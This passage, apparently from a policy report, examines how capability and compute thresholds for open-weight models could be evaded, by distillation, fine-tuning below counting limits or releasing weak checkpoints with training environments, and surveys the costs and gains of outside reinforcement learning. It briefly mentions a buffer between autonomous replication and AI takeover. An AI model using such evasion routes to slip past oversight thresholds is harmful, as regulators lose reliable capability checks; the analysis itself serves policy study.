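A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had eight equally likely options. The proposal replaces C(M) with a quantity meant to track what R(M, A, b) could become, including with artifacts that don't exist yet. If the last stage of training is small, a developer can't lower its training computation much by leaving that stage out.

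The person who had proposed the ARA limit answered that perplexity would never be fashionable in policy and that a compute limit would come too late for Llama 3. They acknowledged the need for a buffer between ARA and an AI takeover, and thought it was large enough. The reply included a concession that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that was much cheaper to run, was already available, so upgrading Llama mattered less.

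Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test of the compute half of the argument. They collected scores for about 7,000 models released from 2022 to 2026 and estimated, for each amount of pretraining computation, a score that 98 percent of post-trained models would not exceed. Their curve has the form

score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ FLOP)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, L is here the height of the curve (not prediction loss), and the model-fitting procedure chooses y₀, L, a and β. The best post-trained scores rose consistently with computation. Base models' own scores often didn't, and some base models scored lower than others trained with less computation. That supports the commenter's view that a base model's test score is a poor guide to its potential.

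Computation was only a moderately better guide, though. When the team fitted curves to older models and checked them against newer ones, the share of newer models below the line was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. The curves stayed accurate on four of six tests but not on mathematics, where the attainable score kept rising. In a separate analysis in the paper, the estimated best attainable score for a 13-billion-weight model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 0.03 out of 1 to 0.94 over the period. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. A compute limit chosen to keep mathematical ability below some level in 2022 would have failed well before 2026. The study did not test perplexity.

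### Ways around compute thresholds

Some techniques can also raise a model's capability without a matching rise in the computation counted toward a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model answers questions. They wrote about the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked.

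In their fine-tuning case, a developer keeps training a model that is just below the threshold and argues that the extra computation doesn't count, an argument that California and the EU now reject. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation. They get there from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how prediction loss falls as computation rises. Loss varied by about 1 percent, so they looked for a 2 percent improvement to be confident that the change was real. If loss falls with computation to the power of 0.15, the necessary increase is

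0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up. The EU's guidelines for outside modifiers later used a third instead of 15 percent.

The developer in the example would stay under both figures. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and they cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent. Their 15 percent figure marks the point where general prediction measurably improves, but a score on one skill can rise a lot before then.

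Their "Incognito" case is closer to the subject. A developer trains a strong model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique, known as distillation, can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. They propose regulating the smaller model whenever the original model was above the threshold, and warn that the scheme's success would depend on whether regulators check for models that companies use only internally.

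Their proposed rule would not cover a release in which the developer published a weak, partly trained checkpoint with a dataset of the strong model's answers and left the distillation to others, because no student model would exist on the day of release. Many datasets released for honest purposes also consist of answers from models, including the Olmo 3 demonstrations that other companies' models generated.

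### Gains that don't come from the base model

Goemans and colleagues argue more broadly that testing models before release works less well as more capability comes from sources other than the model. They call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three that matter now. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model answers. For example, one technique raised Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to the level of larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for narrow purposes. Asset gain comes from restricted resources, such as classified data or specialized hardware. They cite earlier research in which specialized datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have.

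The release in the example doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Goemans and colleagues don't count standard post-training as a non-model gain, so in their terms an outsider who runs a developer's general post-training pipeline is still improving the model, while one who trains on a single published cyber environment is producing a systems gain. Private environments resemble the scheme's restricted assets in some ways, but only until the developer publishes them.

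This case should be easier to anticipate than most of the ones that worry Goemans and colleagues. A developer that publishes its own training pipeline can run it on its own checkpoint and test the result, and often already has, whereas no developer can predict every scaffold that someone will invent next year.

They consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit. The best-known systems gains, such as Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can reach dangerous capabilities even if the highest attainable level stays the same. In the example, the artifacts leave the ceiling at 80 but allow more actors, including the medium actor, to pass 60.

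### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately evading a threshold this way. Pistillo and Villalobos present their loopholes as possibilities and do not accuse any developer of using them. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a deliberate evasion would look like an ordinary release from outside. But there are good reasons to think deliberate evasion is rare.

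American developers have had few rules to evade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* states that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. American open models are also reportedly exempt from the federal testing programme, so their developers gain nothing under it by keeping a model's score down.

Companies also publish weights partly to show how good their models are. Meta promoted Muse Spark Open on its capability, and the model was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). A developer that shipped an unfinished checkpoint would lose high scores and many of the customers who want a model that works immediately. It would also give competitors its environments and training methods.

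A deliberate scheme would involve engineers, test results and internal messages, any of which could expose it. In California, the developer could also face penalties for skipping a test it had promised to run. It would be easier for a dishonest developer to test the finished model badly and keep the training pipeline to itself.

A developer can let customers train its model without publishing the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training loops, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access.

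The incentives would change if the government set a binding capability limit for open models. Lambert quotes a report that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, asked officials in June for exemptions based on capability. Such an exemption would reward a developer for scoring just below the limit. Lambert also expects any such limit to rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, which would make staying below it a greater disadvantage each year.

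How developers would respond is uncertain. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* uses game theory to study a related problem, in which one company decides how openly to release a general model and another fine-tunes it. In this game, the threshold is how open a release must be to count as open source. The base model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a higher threshold would change the first company's decision. The paper doesn't model a capability limit, but it gives a reason to doubt that one penalty would deter every developer.

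## How much does reinforcement learning add to released weights, and at what cost?

Publishing partly trained weights gets around a capability threshold only if someone else can afford to finish the training. Enough teams have trained released weights further to give a rough idea of the cost. In mathematics, coding and office work, they typically gained 5 to 20 percentage points on a benchmark and spent between a few thousand dollars and more than a million. But companies that sell training tasks reported several of the larger gains, and the size of a gain depends heavily on the benchmark.

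### From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to INTELLECT-3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could raise a base model's mathematics scores without any demonstrations. It trained its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems whose answers a program could check, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But DeepSeek used its own staff, data and code, so the run provides little evidence of what an outsider could do.

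The model INTELLECT-3, from late 2025, is a better test. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public library of reward environments, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model with 106 billion weights released by the Chinese developer Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on more than 200 billion tokens of public demonstrations, many of which a DeepSeek model had written. The second was reinforcement learning in environments for mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. The first five held about 73,000 problems before the team filtered out easy ones. Prime Intellect published the environments, the training code and the finished weights.

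The report on INTELLECT-3 gives no scores for the base model, so the total gain is unknown. It compares INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 against 82.0 on AIME 2025, 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and 81.9 against 73.9 on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference was about one point. On these tests, then, a team working with public materials finished the weights better than their original developer did. Scores were still rising when the team stopped training.

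Prime Intellect used 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs for two months, including its experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, a common estimate for the slightly older H100, that would cost about $1.5 million. One step of reinforcement learning used 480 GPUs for around 25 minutes, or about 200 GPU-hours, which would cost $400 at the same rate.

### Runs by companies that sell training tasks

Mercor hires professionals to write tasks and sells them to AI developers. Its benchmark APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each places the model in a simulated company with documents, spreadsheets and email. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that a partner company, Applied Compute, trained Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on 874 similar tasks, using each task once. The share of benchmark tasks that the model solved on its first attempt nearly doubled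 from 3.8 percent, which means the trained model still failed more than 90 percent of them.

A month later, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) described a second run with almost 2,000 tasks in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*. The run took GLM-4.7 from 17th to 4th place on Mercor's leaderboard. The trained model used about 2 million tokens per task, four times as many as before, so some of the improvement may come from using more computation per answer. The original model also ran in a richer scaffold than the trained one, which should have helped it, but the difference makes the gain harder to measure.

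Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (September 2026) describes a larger run using SkyRL, an open-source training framework from Berkeley. The team trained Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-weight model, on 1,928 tasks using 20 GPU servers. Its first-attempt score on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1 to 27.3 percent. Mercor published the training script and the new weights but sells the tasks, so outsiders get the pipeline but not the environments. The trained model is far from the frontier, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4 percent on Mercor's leaderboard.

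The same post shows that a faulty scaffold can lower a model's "before" score. Before training a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion weights, the team fixed faults in its scaffold, such as a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. These repairs raised the model's average reward from 22.7 to 28.7 percent. Mercor estimates that a full pass of training on the faulty scaffold would have raised it by about as much. A vendor that measured the original model in a poor scaffold and the trained one in a good scaffold would attribute the gains from both the scaffold and the training to the tasks.

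*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is by Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, who work for another company that sells training tasks. They used 64 H200s to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 coding tasks. They went through the tasks about once and changed only a small set of added weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent.

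Their scoring rule helps to explain how so few tasks could be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that a group of G attempts all fail or all pass, and so teaches the model nothing under all-or-nothing scoring, is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

If only complete success is rewarded and 5 percent of attempts succeed, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about 66 percent of the time, which makes the group useless for training. Mehta and colleagues instead rewarded each attempt for the share of requested checks it passed, so the model could learn from tasks it never completed. They gave zero to any attempt that broke something that had worked before.

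Their employer, Surge AI, measured how much partial credit matters in another run, with the 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5. In four attempts per task, the model earned some reward on 16.8 percent of training tasks under all-or-nothing scoring and 82.7 percent with partial credit. The company also had to do a round of supervised fine-tuning first because the original model was too weak to learn much from reinforcement learning alone. An environment that gives partial credit is therefore more useful to someone with weak or unfinished weights than one that only reports success or failure.

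### Runs by researchers, and what they cost

Academic and nonprofit groups have reported gains of similar size on smaller models. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) from Ai2 and the University of Washington used a Gemini model to generate 13,565 command-line environments, then trained the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on them. Training raised the model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5 to 29.6 percent and took one to two days on eight H100 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the computing would cost $3,000 to $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Renting isolated machines for the model to work in would have added about $3,150.

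They then used the same method with 12 datasets that other groups had published. The final scores ranged from 15.9 to 28.8 percent, and one dataset left the model with a lower score than it had before training. The 12.9-point gap between the best and worst sets of environments was larger than the gain from training on the best set.

| Run | Starting weights | Training tasks | Hardware and time | Result (percent) | Estimated cost |
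|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senghaas and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, 106 billion | About 73,000, plus software engineering and demonstrations | 512 H200s, two months with experiments | AIME 2025: 88.0, against 82.0 for Z.ai's version | Up to $1.5 million |
| Foody and colleagues, January | GLM-4.6, 355 billion | 874 | Not stated | APEX-Agents: 3.8, nearly doubled | Not stated |
| Mercor, September | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1,928 | 20 servers, time not stated | APEX-Agents: 16.1 to 27.3 | Not stated |
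| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code, 1 trillion | 1,700 | 64 H200s, time not stated | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 67.4 to 82.0 | Not stated |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 13,565 | 8 H100 servers, 1–2 days | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 20.5 to 29.6 | $6,000–$9,000 |

Training a model to imitate a stronger one can be cheaper still. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) compares several ways to train a 32-billion-weight model to fix bugs in real software. One earlier team spent $9,202 on reinforcement learning, at $2 per GPU-hour, and its model solved 39.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Another spent $18,360 and reached 42.2 percent. Shen and colleagues matched the second result for $1,920, including the cost of generating training data, by fine-tuning on demonstrations from a larger open model. But they note that a model trained this way rarely gets much better than the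 one it imitates. Imitation is therefore a cheap way to catch up with existing models, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy and may need reinforcement learning.

Prices are also falling. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a competitive research agent for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for Ai2's earlier DR Tulu. The saving came mostly from more detailed scoring, which cut training steps from 1,900 to 140. At the low end, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes small reinforcement learning runs that took 18.5 and 32 hours on a single H100, including evaluation, which is $37 to $64 of computing. These runs raised a model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 88 to about 93 percent.

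Spending more on compute doesn't guarantee a better model. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten AI agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to finish a base model, then compared the results with NVIDIA's own finished version on 12 benchmarks. Only 10 of the 120 scores beat NVIDIA's. The correlation between GPU-hours used and progress on the benchmarks was −0.01. One agent's model scored 2.3 because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers weren't in the required format. But the agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 produced a model that scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, where NVIDIA's scored 21.7, and an evader may need only one skill.

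### Which stage the gain comes from

Ai2 published scores for every stage of Olmo 3's training. Even mid-training raised the 7-billion-weight model's MATH score from 12.2 to 41.4, using another 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining total. If a developer published the pretrained checkpoint along with the mid-training data, the weights would test as very weak at mathematics, but others could improve them quickly.

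Ettinger and colleagues give these scores for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model as it went through post-training:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
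| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning had already brought the model close to its final MATH score, as it had with the smaller version. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all the later improvement on IFBench, including 20 points from the extra steps Ai2 ran after the first release. The model's knowledge barely changed. If Ai2 had published everything except its environments, outsiders could still have reached the MATH score easily but would have had trouble matching the IFBench score.

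Reinforcement learning also seems to add a lot to agent skills, as it does to IFBench scores. *T1* (2026), which describes a model trained for command-line work, attributes 5.6 points of the model's gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to supervised fine-tuning and another 14.6 to reinforcement learning.

### The cost of finishing compared with pretraining

Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on a cluster of 1,024 H100s in about 56 days, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model and 9 to post-training. If each stage is charged for the whole cluster, the base model cost $2.31 million and post-training cost $442,000. A later 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs added about $226,000. Post-training and the later reinforcement learning together cost about 29 percent as much as the base model.

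An outsider could pay far less, because Ai2 spent much of its post-training budget finding good settings and checking results. For supervised fine-tuning, the team trained four versions with different learning rates (how far each update moves the weights), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Someone who already knew which learning rate worked could do one run in 9,216 GPU-hours, for about $18,000, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of the base model. Ai2's checkpoint blends two of the runs, so reproducing it exactly would cost about $37,000.

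This estimate assumes that the outsider has Ai2's demonstrations, code and settings. Without them, the outsider would also have to pay for the search and produce or find a couple of million worked examples, so the GPU bill understates how much the published artifacts save. Olmo 3 is small by current standards, and the ratio may be higher for frontier models, whose developers now put much more into post-training.

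### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing these runs, since ten points on one test may be much harder to get than ten on another. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Take a model trained with C operations, improve it by fine-tuning or some other method, and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the number of operations that training would have needed to reach that score without the improvement. The gain is

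CEG = C′ / C

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of a model trained with 10^24 operations from 50 to 60. If similar models without the fine-tuning need 5 × 10^24 operations to score 60, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had a gain above 5.

A full calculation needs a series of models of different sizes, which researchers often don't have. They can still get a lower bound when an improved small model beats a larger one that lacks the improvement. INTELLECT-3 is a rough example. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 has about three times as many weights as GLM-4.5-Air, so if Z.ai trained both on similar amounts of text, the larger one took about three times the computation. INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5 on both AIME tests and on LiveCodeBench, so on those tests Prime Intellect's training was worth more than a tripling of computation, on top of whatever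 Z.ai's own post-training achieved. It was worth less than a tripling on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because INTELLECT-3 scored lower than GLM-4.5 on all three.

Newer evidence, such as the thousandfold figure for specialized datasets that Goemans and colleagues cite, points to larger gains in some areas but doesn't give one updated estimate. No later survey seems to apply the measure to reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and the measure may not suit them. Mehta and colleagues report that Kimi K2.7 Code solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before training and 7.6 percent afterwards. Calculating C′ would require predicting how much more pretraining the model would have needed to reach 7.6 percent, which can't be extrapolated from a score of zero.

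### How much carries over to other tests

A model can improve in a training environment by learning its quirks, such as how the scorer works or patterns in the tasks. A regulator would probably test the model on different tasks, so only gains on tests outside that environment matter for a threshold.

In Surge AI's run, the 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5 gained 17.3 points on unseen tasks of the same kind as its training tasks. It gained 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use, so between a fifth and a little over half of the improvement carried over.

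An assessor can't predict a model's score on a threshold test by adding the developer's advertised gain to the released score. Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 60 on some outside test, and a model scores 52 as released. Training in the developer's own environments would raise its score on the developer's tasks by 17 points, and adding that gain to 52 gives 69. If scores on the outside test rose only as much as they did on the three tests in Surge AI's study, the model would score between 55.5 and 61.6. The only reliable way to find out is to do the training and then run the threshold test.

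Some gains generalize well beyond the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues tested their model on six outside benchmarks, four of which appeared after they had collected the training tasks, and it improved on all of them. On SWE-Marathon, where building a complete system can take hours, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5, a 20-point gain that reflects just four more tasks. The pooled improvement across the benchmarks was statistically significant, and the model also improved in two scaffolds it had never used in training.

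Training on one subject can raise scores in another. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the GLM-4.7 model that Applied Compute had trained on law, consulting and finance. Its score on a separate test of professional reasoning rose from 52.5 to 58.2 percent, with one of the strongest gains in medicine. Robinson, who works for Mercor, attributes this to better working habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer. Mehta and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. A rule that restricted environments by subject would miss effects like these.

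The choice of threshold test can also hide the change. The same GLM-4.7 model got much better at long tasks with tools, but its scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam hardly moved, so a threshold based on expert questions would have detected almost no improvement.

Pass-or-fail tests have a similar problem. When Kimi K2.7 Code failed a task in DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models write new software features, its typical attempt still passed 86 percent of the checks for the requested feature. Its score of 31.0 percent made it look further from success than it was, and training on 1,700 tasks raised the score to 43.4 percent. By contrast, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's pass rate on a tool-use benchmark from 48 to 56, after which further training improved its partial scores but not its pass rate. A tester deciding whether released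 weights are close to a threshold would learn more from the pass rate and partial scores together than from the pass rate alone.

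## Can further training supply what the weights lack?

Further training can raise a model's score by making it do reliably what it previously did only occasionally, or by adding an ability that the weights lacked. The difference determines how much a tester can learn from an unfinished checkpoint. If later training mostly brings out existing ability, a tester who collects enough answers from the checkpoint should find signs of that ability. If later training adds ability, prompting alone won't reveal it, and the tester has to do the training, or something close to it, to find out what outsiders could achieve.

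Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems because a program can check the answers.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each in 2 percent of its attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 60 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average scores are:

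| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 73% | 99% |
| Trained | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model scores 15 times higher than the base model on a single attempt (pass@1). With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. A tester who reported only pass@1 would miss that the base model could already solve both.

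In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and made similar comparisons on coding and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

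Given enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning.

Distillation was an exception. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model across the whole range of k. On this evidence, published demonstrations from a stronger model can add something to the weights that reinforcement learning does not.

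Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning can still move a model past a capability threshold by making it more reliable. One correct answer among 256 is useful only to someone who can recognize it, and many real tasks have no answer key. Small differences in reliability also become large over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it finishes 82 percent of the time.

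### Longer training and random rewards

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training, or training in which the model acts in an environment over many turns, would go further. The best-known evidence that longer training does comes from ProRL, an NVIDIA project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL as evidence that such training can uncover behavior that a base model doesn't produce even under extensive sampling.

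A later test was less favorable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. It divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach," meaning success on problems that the original model got wrong in all eight of its completed attempts. Reach also subtracts the reverse cases, where only the original succeeded. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. When ProRL v2 was tested on physics at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within that limit.

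Eight attempts is few, so this method should, if anything, overestimate how many problems the original model couldn't solve. But all 20 models started from weights already trained to reason at length, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. A partly trained checkpoint hasn't had that training, so Yang's small figure may not apply to it.

Results from very small models are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In another experiment, though, 2,000 training steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and better formatting didn't explain the improvement.

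*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scorers, reports that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 500-problem version of MATH by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain must have drawn on something already in the weights.

The Qwen model may have already memorized the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the experiment was repeated, random rewards again helped Qwen but did little for Llama or made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* lists two other possible explanations, a quirk of the training algorithm and the strength of the starting model, and treats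 the question as open. Testers can still avoid the effect of memorization by measuring gains on questions written after the model's training data was collected.

### Checkpoints with the same score and different potential

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. They took checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight predecessor of Olmo 3, and gave each the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5 percent beforehand reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs.

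Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, even training with correct rewards added only 0.4 points on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the checkpoint scored only 2.5 percent, but training with correct rewards raised its score to between 61.5 and 90.5 percent. Random rewards added only 4.3 points at that checkpoint. Once mid-training had begun, random rewards alone could produce large gains, but they did so at some checkpoints and not at others.

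A threshold test of the end-of-pretraining checkpoint would have found almost no arithmetic ability, though a modest amount of further training soon produced a lot of it. Mao and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so it is unclear whether repeated sampling would have revealed this potential. The timing also varied by skill. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could bring the model to 97.5 percent on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5 percent on arithmetic. A regulator therefore couldn't name one point in pretraining before which further training can't produce any skill.

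### How early reinforcement learning begins to help

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained their own model so that they would know exactly what it had seen. It had 1 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They saved checkpoints along the way and continued from each in three ways:

- reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for the correct final answer
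- supervised fine-tuning alone, on worked solutions
- supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the standard order

Each run continued until its results stopped improving. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning began to help at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, 8 percent of the way through pretraining, where it raised the score from about 2 to about 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone scored higher at k = 1 than fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and it matched the standard order. When the team fine-tuned on all the solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning scored higher at k = 8 and k = 32.

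The earliest results were inconsistent. A companion blog post, also called *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved greatly and others not at all, depending only on the random seed. The team ran four seeds and reported the best. Rewards during training looked nearly identical in good and bad runs, so a tester who did one run and watched the reward curve could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

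On MATH, a harder set of problems, reinforcement learning alone added 5 to 10 points but did not catch up with the methods that used worked solutions. Increasing the model to 4 billion weights raised its scores before and after training but did not increase the gain. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain and brought reinforcement learning level with fine-tuning on one solution per problem. How far outsiders can improve a checkpoint may therefore depend more on its pretraining data than on its size.

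Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but pass@32 slipped when it followed supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do. But the mathematics models in the earlier study had no separate fine-tuning stage either, and their base models still scored higher at large k. One possible reason is that modern base models are often trained on worked solutions during mid-training, which could have an effect like fine-tuning. A test that stops at k = 32 may also end before the base model overtakes the trained one.

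The experiment suggests a limit to how far developers could evade a threshold rule by releasing a model very early in training. A score of 18 percent on grade-school problems is still poor, and checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally scored higher after it. Someone who downloaded the 4-billion-token checkpoint would have had to continue pretraining to get a good model.

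The experiment can't show how a frontier model would behave. Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 600 times as many tokens as the small model, whose training data was unusually heavy in mathematics. The team tested one algorithm on short problems with checkable answers, which provides little evidence about long tasks with tools or about dangerous skills.

### When a model has the parts of a skill

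A checkpoint might be able to perform every step of a task and still never complete it. To create this situation, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string by one place, and the other adds three to its first digit. The models learned each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, but they never saw the two combined. None of them solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each.

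Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero because they never earned a reward. The third, Google's Gemma 3 1B, rose to 47.6 percent. Its logs record that before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. A tester relying on pass@64 would have judged the other two models correctly but badly underestimated Gemma.

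After fine-tuning on 100 worked examples of combined problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4 percent of such problems, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 45.2 percent. Without the examples, the same reinforcement learning had no effect. For models that had never practiced the second operation by itself, 100 examples did not help, but 300 followed by reinforcement learning produced scores of 17 to 40 percent.

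These are toy tasks, but they show that a checkpoint could still score zero if a tester trained it with a release's environments but not its demonstrations.

Whether this counts as creating an ability depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities when it builds complex reasoning out of simpler tasks the model can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes such cases to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies reinforcement learning. A threshold rule can be applied without settling this, since the model can do something dangerous afterwards on either account, but the tester must know which materials produced the change.

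### Knowledge left out on purpose

If later training mostly builds on what pretraining supplied, a developer could try to make a release safer by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data that excluded documents on topics related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents.

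The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no decline.

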